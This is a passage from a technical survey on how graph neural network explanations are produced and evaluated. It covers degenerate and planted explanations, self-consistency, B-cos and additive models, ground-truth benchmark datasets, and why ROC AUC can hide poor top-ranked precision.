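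The worst case was a version of PIGNN that classified every BA-2motifs test graph correctly. Deleting its explanations changed the predicted label in 1% of graphs, while deleting random subgraphs changed it in 50%. The explanations apparently left out the parts of the graph that the network was using. Christiansen and colleagues suggest that prototype networks may be faithful to their prototypes but lose that faithfulness when they translate a prototype back into nodes and edges. That would not explain the mixed results for GISST, which has no prototypes.

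### A code between extractor and classifier

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, describe a more basic failure. Suppose that every graph contains red and blue nodes, joined at random, plus one green node and one violet node that have no edges. The label is 1 if blue nodes outnumber red ones and 0 otherwise. A self-explaining network can solve this task perfectly as follows:

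- The extractor counts the colours. It returns the violet node if blue is in the majority, and the green node if not.
- The classifier outputs 1 for violet and 0 for green.

The explanation for every prediction is a single green or violet node. Every graph contains nodes of both colors, so the presence of either color can't be evidence for either label. The extractor classifies the graph itself and uses the color of the node it selects to pass the label to the classifier. Azzolin and colleagues call such explanations degenerate. The choice of color for each label is also arbitrary, since swapping green and violet in both the extractor and the classifier gives a second perfectly accurate network with the opposite explanations.

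The training loss does not rule this out. Azzolin and colleagues prove that degenerate explanations can reach the lowest possible loss in GSAT and four other self-explaining networks. For GSAT, which can score nodes instead of edges, the proof goes like this:

1. Give the green or violet node a score of 1, according to the label, and every other node a score of r.
2. The classifier compares the scores of the green and violet nodes and always predicts the right label, so the cross-entropy is zero.
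3. Nodes with a score of r add nothing to the penalty. The one node with a score of 1 adds −ln r, before weighting.
4. If every score must be either r or 1, and at least one node must have a score of 1, no explanation can cost less.

With r = 0.7, the code adds 0.36 to the loss and a truthful explanation of five nodes adds 1.78, so the loss can be lower with the code. A second theorem extends the argument from single nodes to subgraphs, provided that the uninformative subgraphs are no larger than the true explanation. The requirement that scores be exactly r or 1 is an idealisation. Both theorems show that a degenerate solution exists, but not how often training finds it.

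### Planting a false explanation, and finding one by accident

Azzolin and colleagues first produced degenerate explanations on purpose. They chose a false explanation for each class, such as background patches for handwritten digits or punctuation marks for sentence sentiment. They then trained three kinds of network, GSAT, DIR and SMGNN, to predict the label and give high scores to the chosen nodes. SMGNN is a self-explaining network with a size penalty.

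Across four datasets, the networks' explanations matched the planted ones in 11 of 12 cases, with an F1 score of at least 92% for agreement. The exception was SMGNN on sentences, where agreement was 96.5% on validation data similar to the training data but 59% on a test set that differs from it. GSAT's accuracy on sentence sentiment fell only from 84.0% to 82.6%, even though its explanations pointed to commas and full stops. DIR's accuracy on digits rose from 42% to 95%, perhaps because the planted code made it easier for the network's two parts to work together.

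Someone who controls training could use this method to hide a classifier's reliance on a protected attribute. They could also train the network to present the ground-truth motif as its explanation, and Azzolin and colleagues report that networks can learn to do this while relying on features outside the motif. A high AUC would then be evidence only that the network had been trained to present the motif.

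They next trained the same networks with the ordinary losses, but with settings that encouraged small explanations. To look for degenerate cases, they used their Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which keeps the explanation, restores different parts of the rest of the graph, and rejects the explanation if the network gives any of the resulting graphs a different label. EST is a sampled version of the prime implicant condition from the previous section.

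| Network and data | Accuracy | What the explanations highlighted | Rejected by EST |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN, coloured nodes | 98.9% | Green and violet nodes | 87% |
| DIR, coloured nodes | 98.0% | Green and violet nodes | 70% |
| SMGNN, digits | 86.8% | Background patches | 99.5% |
| GSAT, MUTAG | 80.6% | Single, weakly informative atoms | 65% |
| GSAT, digits | 94.7% | The digit | 2% |
| GSAT, sentences | 84.0% | The whole sentence | 0% |

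So degenerate explanations can arise without an attacker, although they are not inevitable. The settings probably matter a great deal. DIR keeps a fixed share of the nodes, and Azzolin and colleagues cut that share from 50% to 1% on the coloured graphs, which left few nodes for truthfully explaining a majority vote. The last row shows the opposite failure, in which an explanation contains the whole sentence and passes EST automatically because nothing is left to restore.

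EST was more reliable than older scores, but it still missed some deceptive explanations. It rejected about half of the planted explanations on coloured graphs, while an older test that swaps in the rest of another graph rejected at most 3%. On MUTAG, the older test rejected 99%, slightly more than EST. EST can also reject a good explanation because one of the altered graphs it uses is unlike anything in the training data. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider a false alarm less harmful than a deceptive explanation that passes.

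### Feeding the network its own explanation

*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* documents that self-explaining networks often change their mask when given their own explanation as input, and looks for the cause.

The direct cause is message passing, because the extractor computes each edge's score from node vectors that depend on the surrounding edges. In the toy network, node e of the house has three neighbours and holds the value 3 after one layer. If the first mask gives the edge into the tree a weight of 0.3, node e holds 2.3 on the second pass. Every score that depends on node e can then change, although the network's parameters are the same.

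This does not explain why the motif's edges mostly keep their scores. The paper's hypothesis is that training gives some edges a stable signal for or against inclusion, which comes from features that survive the masking, and that the remaining edges have no such signal, so their scores drift with their surroundings. A size penalty limits the total weight the network can assign. A moderate penalty removes unimportant edges from the group with positive signals, but a very strong one starts to reduce the weight of important edges as well.

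To test this, the researchers trained SMGNN on BA-2motifs with penalties of different strengths. For each edge, they compared the change in its score between the two passes with the average change among its neighbours. With a weak penalty, the two changes were only weakly correlated for motif edges. The correlation grew with the penalty, and at a strength of 1 it could exceed the correlation for other edges. Accuracy fell from about 95–97% to 81% over the same range. These results fit the hypothesis, but they are only a correlation from one network and one dataset, and some correlation would be expected anyway because neighbouring edges share a node.

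The proposed remedy, Self-Denoising, lowers the scores of edges that change. If m₁ and m₂ are an edge's scores on the first and second pass, its new score is

max(0, (1 − η · |m₁ − m₂|) · m₁),

where η sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that a house edge scores 0.80 and then 0.78, while a tree edge scores 0.90 and then 0.40. The first pass ranks the tree edge higher. With η = 1, the new scores are 0.78 for the house edge and 0.45 for the tree edge, which puts them in the right order. Any η above 0.23 would do.

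Self-Denoising needs one extra pass through the network and no retraining, and the paper reports about 4–6% overhead. It improved explanations across the networks and datasets tested. If the strength η is too large, the mask changes so much that the classifier's prediction may change too.

However, an explanation can be self-consistent without being honest. In the task with coloured nodes, a graph containing only the green node has no red or blue nodes. The rule resolves this tie in favour of green, so the extractor returns the green node again. This degenerate explanation is therefore self-consistent, and Self-Denoising would leave its score unchanged.

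### B-cos GNNs: splitting the output into exact contributions

Another way to avoid the problem is to have no extractor. The whole graph goes into the prediction, but the network's calculations are restricted so that the output splits exactly into contributions from its inputs. Groß and colleagues do this with the B-cos transform, which replaces the usual combination of a linear layer and a nonlinear activation function. For an input vector x and a weight vector w of length 1, its output is

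‖x‖ · |cos(x, w)|^B · sgn(cos(x, w)).

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, and cos(x, w) measures how closely x and w are aligned. With B = 1, this is an ordinary linear layer. A larger B shrinks the output unless x and w are closely aligned. Training therefore favors weights that resemble the patterns the network responds to.

The same output can be written as |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) · w · x. For any given input, the cosine factor is a number, so the transform acts as a linear map whose weights depend on the input. Summing neighbours' messages is also linear. For each graph, a GNN made only of these operations therefore reduces to one matrix multiplied by the node features. Multiplying each feature by its entry in that matrix gives its contribution to the class score, and the contributions add up exactly to that score. Computing them takes one forward and one backward pass.

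For x = (3, 4), w = (0.8, 0.6) and B = 2, the cosine is 0.96 and the output is 4.61. The input-dependent weights are (0.768, 0.576), so each feature contributes 2.30.

Setting the first feature to zero, so that x = (0, 4), reduces the cosine to 0.6 and the output to 1.44. The output drops by 3.17 rather than by the feature's contribution of 2.30 because the weights change with the input. An exact decomposition accounts for the network's output on one graph but does not predict its output on another, so a subgraph of the nodes with the largest contributions need not be sufficient or necessary for the prediction.

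Exactness alone is also a weak property. Groß and colleagues point out that a network with ordinary ReLU activations can similarly be rewritten as an input-dependent linear map. B-cos additionally encourages alignment, which is meant to make the contributions meaningful, and the evidence for that is empirical.

The method assigns contributions to nodes and their features but not to edges. This is awkward for the running example, where all nodes have the same features and the edge between b and c distinguishes a house from a ring. The method also requires sum aggregation. With B = 2, the F1 score for predictions fell from 0.80 to 0.72 on NCI1, a set of molecules tested against lung cancer cells, and from 0.79 to 0.73 on molecules tested against HIV. On digits it rose from 0.86 to 0.93.

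### Graph additive models

Additive models go further and build the prediction from simple functions that a person can plot. A graph neural additive network (GNAN) learns one function for each node feature and another for distance, multiplies them, and adds up the results over all pairs of nodes. Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Additive Models Disentangling Feature, Topology, and Interactions*, find three faults in this design:

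- A node's importance includes contributions from other nodes. If node u contributes 1, node v contributes 0 and the distance function gives the pair a weight of 0.5, then v gets an importance of 0.5 merely for being near u.
- Distances do not determine structure. Two graphs can have the same distances from every node even though only one of them contains triangles, and GNAN then gives both the same score if their features match.
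- Multiplication mixes the effects. The product (3 + x)(2 + u) contains a part that depends only on the feature x, a part that depends only on the distance term u, and a part that depends on both.

Their own model, AMIGA, replaces distances with small patterns, such as triangles, that occur more often in the training graphs than in randomly rewired versions of them. For each node v, let x_v be its features and c_v its counts of the patterns that contain it. The model computes

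score = β₀ + Σ_v [F(x_v) + S(c_v) + A(x_v) · B(c_v)].

F is the effect of features, S is the effect of structure, and the product A · B is their interaction. Each of the four functions is a sum of functions of one variable.

For one molecule in the larger version of MUTAG, features contributed −0.70 to the model's score, structure 0.12 and interactions −2.25. Adding the constant β₀ = 0.67 gives exactly the model's score of −2.16. Most of the interaction came from three bromine atoms, each contributing −0.64 through its place in one pattern. This kind of explanation can show that an atom matters only in a certain setting, which a list of selected edges cannot show.

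The split depends on a reference point, because a constant can move from one term to another without changing any prediction. AMIGA sets this point by making each function average zero over the training data, with every graph weighted equally. This makes the three totals unique, but the interaction can still be divided into pairs of one feature and one pattern in more than one way. Another set of functions could therefore give the same predictions and assign the bromine effect differently.

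Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues also warn against reading the contributions as the effects of deleting a pattern, because deleting one bond of a triangle can create or destroy other patterns, which changes several terms at once. The transparency also reduces accuracy. On the mutagenicity data, AMIGA's predictions had a ROC AUC of 0.828, compared with 0.868 for GIN and 0.751 for GNAN. On NCI1, AMIGA scored 10 points lower than GIN.

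## Where ground-truth subgraphs come from

Computing a ROC AUC for an explanation requires a ground-truth subgraph to compare it with. Dataset makers create this subgraph by planting a motif, applying a chemical rule or asking people to mark the relevant parts. It shows what should determine the label, but a classifier may have learned something else.

### Planted motifs

The four node classification datasets in the GNNExplainer and PGExplainer experiments are each one large graph with many copies of a motif. Luo and colleagues describe them as follows:

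- BA-Shapes has 80 houses on a base graph of 300 nodes. The base is a Barabási–Albert (BA) graph, which grows node by node, and new nodes tend to join nodes that already have many neighbours. Some random edges add noise. A node's label is its position in the house (top, middle or bottom) or "outside".
- BA-Community combines two BA-Shapes graphs. Nodes also have random features whose distribution differs between the two halves, and there are eight classes.
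- Tree-Cycles attaches six-node rings to a binary tree. The label is whether a node belongs to a ring.
- Tree-Grid uses 3-by-3 grids, with 12 edges each, instead of rings.

Luo and colleagues describe both tree datasets as having 80 motifs. That matches Tree-Grid, whose 1,231 nodes make up a 511-node tree and 80 grids, but Tree-Cycles has only 871 nodes, enough for the same tree and 60 rings.

Each graph in BA-2motifs is a BA graph with a motif attached, which is a house in half of the graphs and a ring in the other half. Luo and colleagues report 800 graphs in their description of the dataset but 1,000 in their table of statistics. The table also lists a total of 25,000 nodes, which fits 1,000 graphs of 25 nodes each.

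Spurious-Motif adds a misleading correlation between motif and base graph. *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), which introduced DIR, describes 18,000 graphs, each with a motif (ring, house or crane) and a base (tree, ladder or wheel). In training, each motif has its matching base with probability b and each of the other two with probability (1 − b)/2, so there is no correlation when b = 1/3. When b = 0.9, 90% of houses have a ladder as their base, 5% a tree and 5% a wheel. A classifier that recognises only the base would then be right 90% of the time in training, but only a third of the time on test graphs, where the pairing is random.

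The test set also includes graphs with larger bases, which makes the task hard even without the correlation. An ordinary GNN trained on balanced data reached only 43% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Of the five edges DIR scored highest, on average only 1.3 were motif edges with balanced data and 1.0 at b = 0.9, though this was better than the other networks in the comparison.

In other planted datasets, a label can have more than one reason. *TopInG* (2025) includes BA-HouseOrGrid, where a graph belongs to class 1 if it contains a house or a grid. If it contains both, either is enough for the label, as in the earlier case of two houses.

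Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022), in *BAGEL*, add ground-truth explanations to real data and check that they affect the classifier. In citation networks, where nodes are papers and edges are citations, they find nodes that a classifier mislabels. They connect each one to ten training nodes that share its correct label, then retrain the classifier. If the retrained classifier labels a node correctly, the added edges become the ground truth for that node. In the Cora network, this corrected 79 of 88 errors by one classifier. GNNExplainer's 20 highest-ranked nodes included 84% of the added neighbours on average. A corrected prediction is good evidence that the classifier used the new edges, though retraining can also change predictions for other reasons.

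### ShapeGGen and GraphXAI

Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, built a generator, ShapeGGen, to avoid three common faults in answer keys. A label may have several valid explanations, the trained classifier may be too weak to have learned the intended one, or a trivial method, such as picking random edges, may recover the key. ShapeGGen creates node classification tasks as follows:

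1. It starts with many copies of a motif, 1,200 houses in the standard version, and grows each into a small subgraph of about 11 nodes.
2. It joins the subgraphs with random edges. If a new edge would bring too many motifs next to any node, the generator removes it.
3. It labels each node by the number of motifs that include at least one of its direct neighbours. In the standard version, this is one or two.
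4. It gives each node 11 features, of which 4 are related to the label.
5. It marks the motif nodes and edges near each node as the structural key, and the 4 informative features as a separate key.

Labels that count motifs help make the ground-truth explanation unique. One house completely explains the label "at least one house", but not the label "two houses". The limit on nearby motifs keeps the number of classes fixed.

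But the construction doesn't fully guarantee a unique key. The classifier can also predict the label from the informative features, so it can do well without recognising any houses. The paper's structural key also covers motifs up to three edges from the node, while the label depends only on motifs that reach the node's direct neighbours. The key can therefore include houses that have no effect on the label.

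Agarwal and colleagues released ShapeGGen as part of GraphXAI, a library of datasets, explainers and scores. They measured agreement with the ground-truth subgraph by the Jaccard index, the number of nodes in both the explanation and the ground truth divided by the number in either. On the standard graph, SubgraphX scored 0.324, PGExplainer 0.194 and GNNExplainer 0.102, while random nodes scored 0.148. When they scored edges instead, SubgraphX again led with 0.271, followed by GNNExplainer at 0.152, the random baseline at 0.135 and PGExplainer at 0.117.

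They also report that explainers fail when the true subgraph is large. They compared graphs with planted triangles to graphs with planted houses, and measured faithfulness rather than overlap with the true subgraph. Their unfaithfulness score is 0 when the classifier gives the same probabilities on the explanation alone as on the whole graph, and approaches 1 as the probabilities diverge. Averaged over eight explainers, the score was 60% lower for triangles than for houses.

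This is weak evidence that size itself is the problem, because the two sets of graphs also differ in subgraph size and in how clearly the node features separate the classes. Every explanation also keeps only the top 25% of nodes. In a neighbourhood of 16 nodes, that is four nodes, enough for a triangle but not for a five-node house, so even a perfect ranking would lose part of the house. The figures for houses are also inconsistent. The text gives an average unfaithfulness of 0.75, but the main results for node explanations on the standard house graph average 0.48.

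Explanations were also 56% more faithful on graphs where connected nodes tend to have similar features than on graphs where they tend to differ.

### Mutagenic molecules

The larger version of MUTAG contains 4,337 molecules of about 30 atoms each, labeled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. The ground-truth subgraphs come from separate chemical knowledge that carbon rings with NO₂ or NH₂ groups are mutagenic.

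Luo and colleagues count only the groups as motifs and treat the rings, which occur in both classes, as the base graph. They exclude non-mutagenic molecules, which have no such motif, from the scoring, so an explainer could highlight arbitrary bonds in them without lowering its score.

Treating rings as background is debatable, because a classifier might respond to the combination of a ring and an NO₂ group. An explainer that correctly included the ring would then get a lower score. Agarwal and colleagues describe rings together with these groups as valid explanations, although their dataset summary lists only the groups.

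The groups also don't account for many of the labels. For GraphXAI, Agarwal and colleagues kept only the 1,768 of the 4,337 molecules whose label matched the presence or absence of five known toxic patterns, including NO₂ and NH₂. Results "on MUTAG" may also come from the smaller dataset of the same name, which has 188 molecules averaging 18 atoms.

### Labels computed from a rule

Using a program to assign the labels removes this uncertainty. *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proposed testing explainers on tasks with computable ground truth. For example, a program can search each molecule for a benzene ring, label the molecule by whether it contains one, and record the matching atoms as the ground truth. The rule is right by definition because the labels come from it rather than from a laboratory measurement.

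GraphXAI includes three such tasks. Benzene has 12,000 molecules. Fluoride-Carbonyl has 8,671, and its positive class requires both fluorine and a carbonyl group (a carbon atom double-bonded to oxygen). Alkane-Carbonyl requires both an unbranched alkane (a simple carbon chain) and a carbonyl group. Agarwal and colleagues give the size of Alkane-Carbonyl as 1,125 molecules in one place and 4,326 in another.

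A rule can have several correct answers. If it requires a fluorine atom and a carbonyl group, a molecule with three fluorine atoms and two carbonyl groups has six pairs that satisfy it. GraphXAI compares an explanation with every correct subgraph and uses the best match. SubgraphX did well on one chemical rule but not on another. On Benzene, it had the highest overlap, 0.371, compared with 0.108 for random nodes. On Fluoride-Carbonyl, it scored 0.008, compared with 0.087 for random nodes.

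Computed keys can also be numerical. For the water–octanol partition coefficient, which measures how a substance divides between water and an oily liquid, a standard formula adds up a contribution from each atom, and these contributions can serve as the key. *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity* (2021) discusses a dataset that pairs this key with measured solubility, a different property. It suggests training the model to predict the partition coefficient instead, so that the label and the key match.

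Groß and colleagues plant a benzene ring with two halogen atoms on real molecular scaffolds, which gives a ground-truth subgraph of eight atoms. The nine classes come from three halogens (chlorine, fluorine and bromine) and three arrangements of the two atoms on the ring. Atom types identify only the halogen and structure identifies only the arrangement, so either alone leaves three possible classes.

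### B-XAIC and molecules with nothing to highlight

A key is empty when a molecule lacks the pattern, and ROC AUC is then undefined. Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, test these cases separately. They selected 50,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a public database, and defined seven tasks:

- Three tasks ask whether the molecule contains boron, phosphorus or any halogen.
- Two ask whether it contains an indole, a particular pair of fused rings, or any of 480 patterns that chemists associate with false positives in laboratory screens (PAINS).
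- Two ask whether it has more than four rings, or a ring with more than six atoms.

When the pattern is present, they compute ROC AUC against the matching atoms or bonds. When no part should stand out, they check for outliers, which are scores that fall outside the range of the middle half of the scores by more than 1.5 times the width of that range. The explanation passes only if there are no outliers. An explainer that gives every atom the same score, such as 4.5 or 0, therefore passes.

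The rule sometimes gives the wrong result. Suppose none of a molecule's 30 atoms matters. An explainer that scores 28 atoms at 0 and two at 0.01 fails, because the middle half of the scores has no spread. An explainer that scores 15 atoms at 0 and 15 at 1 passes, although it has highlighted half the molecule.

The table shows some of the results for a GIN classifier, averaged over the tasks. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method, and PGMExplainer fits a simple probabilistic model to the classifier's responses to altered inputs.

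| Explainer | Scores for | AUC when the pattern is present | Pass rate when nothing should stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | Atoms | 0.87 | 41% |
| GNNExplainer | Atoms | 0.67 | 68% |
| SubgraphX | Atoms | 0.74 | 94% |
| PGMExplainer | Atoms | 0.76 | 98% |
| Guided backpropagation | Bonds | 0.70 | 30% |
| PGExplainer | Bonds | 0.72 | 2% |

PGExplainer had the best AUC for bonds but almost always singled out some bonds even when none mattered. Scoring only mutagenic molecules, as in MUTAG, would hide this fault. Testing on molecules with empty keys also matters because they make up 98% of the boron task, though only 1% of the ring-counting task.

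Proszewska and colleagues checked whether the classifier relied on the key by replacing its atoms with carbon. The classifier's F1 score fell from nearly 100% to below 1% on the three single-atom tasks and from 99% to 9% for indoles. For PAINS, it fell from 94% to 40%, so the classifier was probably using other features as well. They did not run this check on the ring tasks.

B-XAIC tests whether an explainer can recover a simple structural rule, and Proszewska and colleagues compare it to a software unit test. A good score does not show that the explainer would give useful explanations of more complex chemical properties.

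### Human annotation

For some data, people can mark the evidence. Rathee and colleagues used 2,000 movie reviews in which annotators had highlighted the passages that justified a positive or negative label. They turned each review into a graph with words as nodes and an edge between any two words within three words of each other. The graphs average 501 nodes, and the highlighted passages average 165 words.

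Most explainers' rankings matched the annotators' choices only modestly, scoring between 0.37 and 0.54 on a measure for which random rankings would score about 0.33. Grad-CAM, a gradient method, scored 0.67. Rathee and colleagues call this agreement plausibility and reject the term "accuracy", because a classifier can reach the right label from words that people would not highlight. A low score may be due to either the classifier or the explainer, and this comparison cannot distinguish between the two causes.

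In MNIST-75sp, a dataset of graphs made from images of handwritten digits, the ground-truth subgraphs come from the images themselves, without annotators. Each subgraph consists of all the image patches that aren't black, so its size varies from graph to graph, as Miao and colleagues note.

### How much of each graph is the answer

The share of edges that belong to the ground-truth subgraphs varies widely between datasets. The shares in the table are calculated from published totals where possible, counting each edge once. The share for Tree-Cycles is based on an assumed 60 rings.

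| Dataset | Size | Ground truth | Share of edges | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 1 graph, 700 nodes | Houses, 6 edges each | 23% | Edges outside the houses |
| BA-Community | 1 graph, 1,400 nodes | Houses, 6 edges each | 22% | Edges outside the houses |
| Tree-Cycles | 1 graph, 871 nodes | Rings, 6 edges each | 37% | Edges outside the rings |
| Tree-Grid | 1 graph, 1,231 nodes | Grids, 12 edges each | 56% | Edges outside the grids |
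| BA-2motifs | 1,000 graphs | House (6 edges) or ring (5) | 21% | Base graph and connecting edge |
| Spurious-Motif | 18,000 graphs | Ring, house or crane | Not given | Edges outside the motif |
| ShapeGGen, standard | 1 graph, 13,150 nodes | Houses, 6 edges each | 31% | Nearby edges outside the key |
| MUTAG, larger version | 4,337 molecules | NO₂ and NH₂, 2 bonds each | 6% for one group | Other bonds in mutagenic molecules |
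| Benzene | 12,000 molecules | Benzene rings, 6 bonds each | 27% for one ring | Bonds outside the rings |
| B-XAIC, indole task | 50,000 molecules | Indole | 31% if present | Other bonds if present |
| Movie reviews | 2,000 graphs | Highlighted words | 33% of nodes | Other words |

In the node classification datasets, an explainer works only on the neighbourhood of one node, where the share of edges in the ground-truth subgraph can be very different. A precision of 30% among an explainer's top-ranked edges is well above chance when the ground truth is a single NO₂ group, but about chance when it is an indole.

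Edges that connect a motif to the rest of the graph also count as negatives. Examples are the edge between the house and the tree in BA-2motifs and the bond between an NO₂ group and a carbon ring in MUTAG. An explainer therefore scores lower if it ranks that bond above the two bonds inside the NO₂ group.

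## How ROC AUC scores an explanation, and what the number hides

ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well an explainer's scores rank the ground-truth edges above all the others. The measure was developed for judging classifiers. Here the explainer acts as the classifier, sorting edges into those that belong to the explanation and those that do not.

### From edge scores to a curve

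For a single graph, the calculation has four steps:

1. Label each edge positive if it belongs to the ground-truth subgraph and negative if it does not.
2. Sort the edges by the explainer's score.
3. Lower a threshold from above the highest score to below the lowest. At each threshold, keep the edges that score at least that much, and compute the true positive rate (the share of positive edges kept) and the false positive rate (the share of negative edges kept).
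4. Plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate and take the area under the curve.

Suppose that, in the 26-edge house graph, an explainer gives its two highest scores to tree edges, the next six to the house edges, and the lowest 18 to the rest.

| Edges kept | House edges among them | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
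| 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 26 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 |

The curve starts at the bottom left, runs along the bottom to 0.10, rises straight to the top, and then runs along the top to the right corner. The area under it is a rectangle 0.90 wide and 1 high, so the AUC is 0.90. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores average 0.5.

### Counting pairs

The same number comes from comparing edges two at a time. Each negative edge moves the curve to the right by 1/20, at a height equal to the share of house edges that rank above it. The total area is therefore the share of all pairs of one house edge and one other edge in which the house edge ranks higher. With P positive edges i, N negative edges j and scores s,

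AUC = (1 / (P · N)) · Σ_i Σ_j ([s_i > s_j] + ½ · [s_i = s_j]).

Each square bracket is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the formula in this form, with half credit for ties. The example has 6 × 20 = 120 pairs. Each of the two tree edges at the top outranks all six house edges, so 12 pairs are in the wrong order and the AUC is 108/120 = 0.90.

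Because of the half credit, an explainer that gives every edge the same score gets exactly 0.5. Groß and colleagues print a version without the half credit, which would give such an explainer 0 if implemented literally. In *DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer For Graph Neural Networks* (2023), the trained explainer RGExplainer always scored 0.5 on Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid without pre-training. Random rankings would vary around 0.5 from run to run, so a constant 0.5 suggests the explainer gave all edges equal scores.

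### AUC is not precision

A user usually sees only the highest-scored edges. Precision at k is the share of the top k edges that belong to the ground-truth subgraph. In the example, precision at 6 is 4/6, or 0.67, while the AUC is 0.90.

The gap can be much larger in a bigger graph. Suppose the house is attached to a graph with 200 other edges, and six of those rank above all six house edges while the rest rank below them. Only 36 of the 1,200 pairs are in the wrong order, so the AUC is 0.97. But none of the top six edges is in the house, so precision at 6 is zero, and a user who looks at those six edges gets an entirely wrong explanation.

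The difference comes from the false positive rate, which divides the number of wrongly kept edges by the total number of negative edges. *Learning Discriminative and Generalizable Anomaly Detector for Dynamic Graph with Limited Supervision* (2026) describes the same problem in detecting rare events, where a large number of false alarms barely changes the rate if there are enough negatives. Precision divides by the number of edges kept, so the edges at the bottom of the ranking don't affect it.

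Several other scores also concentrate on the top of the ranking:

- Recall is the share of ground-truth edges that the explanation contains.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.
- The Jaccard index can compare edges as well as nodes. For four correct edges out of six, with a motif of six, it is 4/8 = 0.50, because the two sets share four edges and contain eight between them.
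- Average precision takes the precision at the rank of each ground-truth edge and averages these values. It is one way of computing the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold falls.

| Ranking | AUC | Precision at 6 | Jaccard index at 6 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 edges, two others above the house | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
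| 26 edges, six others above the house | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 206 edges, six others above the house | 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |

The second and third rankings have the same top 12 edges. The only difference is that the third has 180 more edges at the bottom, which raises the AUC from 0.70 to 0.97 and leaves the other scores unchanged.

When the explanation and the motif have the same number of edges, precision, recall and F1 are equal. They differ when the explanation is larger than the motif. For example, an explanation with 14 edges that includes all 6 edges of the house motif has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.43 and an F1 of 0.60.

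Papers often call AUC "accuracy", which makes these differences easy to miss. Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, found that "accuracy" meant ROC AUC for GNNExplainer, but for an early version of Zorro it meant the rate at which important edges match the ground truth, and for CF-GNNExplainer it meant the share of explanations that are correct. Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index*, report that their explainer, MAGE, increases "explanation accuracy" by up to 27.55%. That figure is a rise in AUC from 0.784 to 1.000 on mutagenic molecules.

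A percentage gain in AUC is also hard to interpret because chance is 0.5, not 0. Luo and colleagues describe the rise from 0.742 to 0.926 on BA-2motifs as a 24.7% improvement. The share of wrongly ordered pairs fell from 25.8% to 7.4%, a 71% reduction, so the percentage depends on whether it is calculated from the AUC or from the share of wrongly ordered pairs.

"AUC" does not always refer to a ROC curve. *Edge-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2021) measures the share of ground-truth edges among the five or six highest-scored edges. It also reports an "AUC", which is the area under a curve of the classifier's output as the researchers remove the top one to five edges.

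### The case for AUC

The main advantage of AUC is that it needs no threshold. GNNExplainer returns weights between 0 and 1, while a gradient method can return numbers of any size. A threshold of 0.5 might be unfair to GNNExplainer and would be meaningless for the gradient method. AUC uses only the order of the scores, so it can compare both methods without rescaling either.

ROC AUC also has a fixed chance level of 0.5 on any dataset, whereas the expected precision of random scores depends on the motif's share of the edges, from about 0.06 for a single NO₂ group to 0.56 for the motifs in Tree-Grid. Average precision has the same drawback. For a six-edge motif, random rankings have an expected average precision of about 0.32 in the 26-edge graph and 0.05 in the 206-edge graph, so a score of 0.35 is close to chance in the small graph but far above it in the large one.

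With AUC, the researcher also does not have to tell the explainer how large the motif is. Precision at 6 makes sense only if the researcher already knows that the motif has six edges, and a dataset such as BA-2motifs has motifs of two sizes. AUC is less sensitive to small changes in the ranking. When a house edge and an edge outside the house swap places at ranks 6 and 7, precision at 6 changes by 0.17, but AUC changes by only 1/120, or about 0.008.

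These advantages matter more for testing whether an explainer has found any signal at all than for judging whether the displayed subgraph is right. The high AUC for the 206-edge graph is correct, since the explainer did rank the house edges above 97% of the others, but that ranking is not high enough for someone who sees only six edges.

### Precision-recall curves for GNNExplainer

Himmelhuber and colleagues measured how much the choice of score matters. They ran GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles, the node classification datasets with planted houses and rings, using a three-layer graph convolutional network. The table gives the average scores, including recall for explanations of 6 and 20 edges.

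| Node explained | ROC AUC | Area under precision-recall curve | Recall, 6 edges | Recall, 20 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of house | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Shoulder of house | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Bottom of house | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Ring | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

For shoulder nodes, the ROC AUC is nearly perfect, yet the top six edges contain only about half of the house. Explanations of shoulder nodes score much better than those of ring nodes by ROC AUC, but slightly worse by the area under the precision-recall curve.

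The ROC and precision-recall areas have different chance levels, so the 47-point gap between them for shoulder nodes does not by itself mean that GNNExplainer did badly. The base graph of BA-Shapes has hubs with many neighbours, so a node's neighbourhood may contain many edges outside the house, in which case a precision-recall area of 0.51 would be far above chance. Even so, the researchers had a practical reason to prefer the precision-recall area, because it falls when wrong edges appear near the top of the ranking, where a user will look.

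The paper defines recall in a way that describes precision. But its results for 20 edges must be recall, because at most six of 20 edges can belong to a six-edge motif, which limits precision to 30%. The paper also lists a standard deviation of 0.91 for the ROC AUC of shoulder nodes. This is probably a misprint, because scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.98 can't vary that much.

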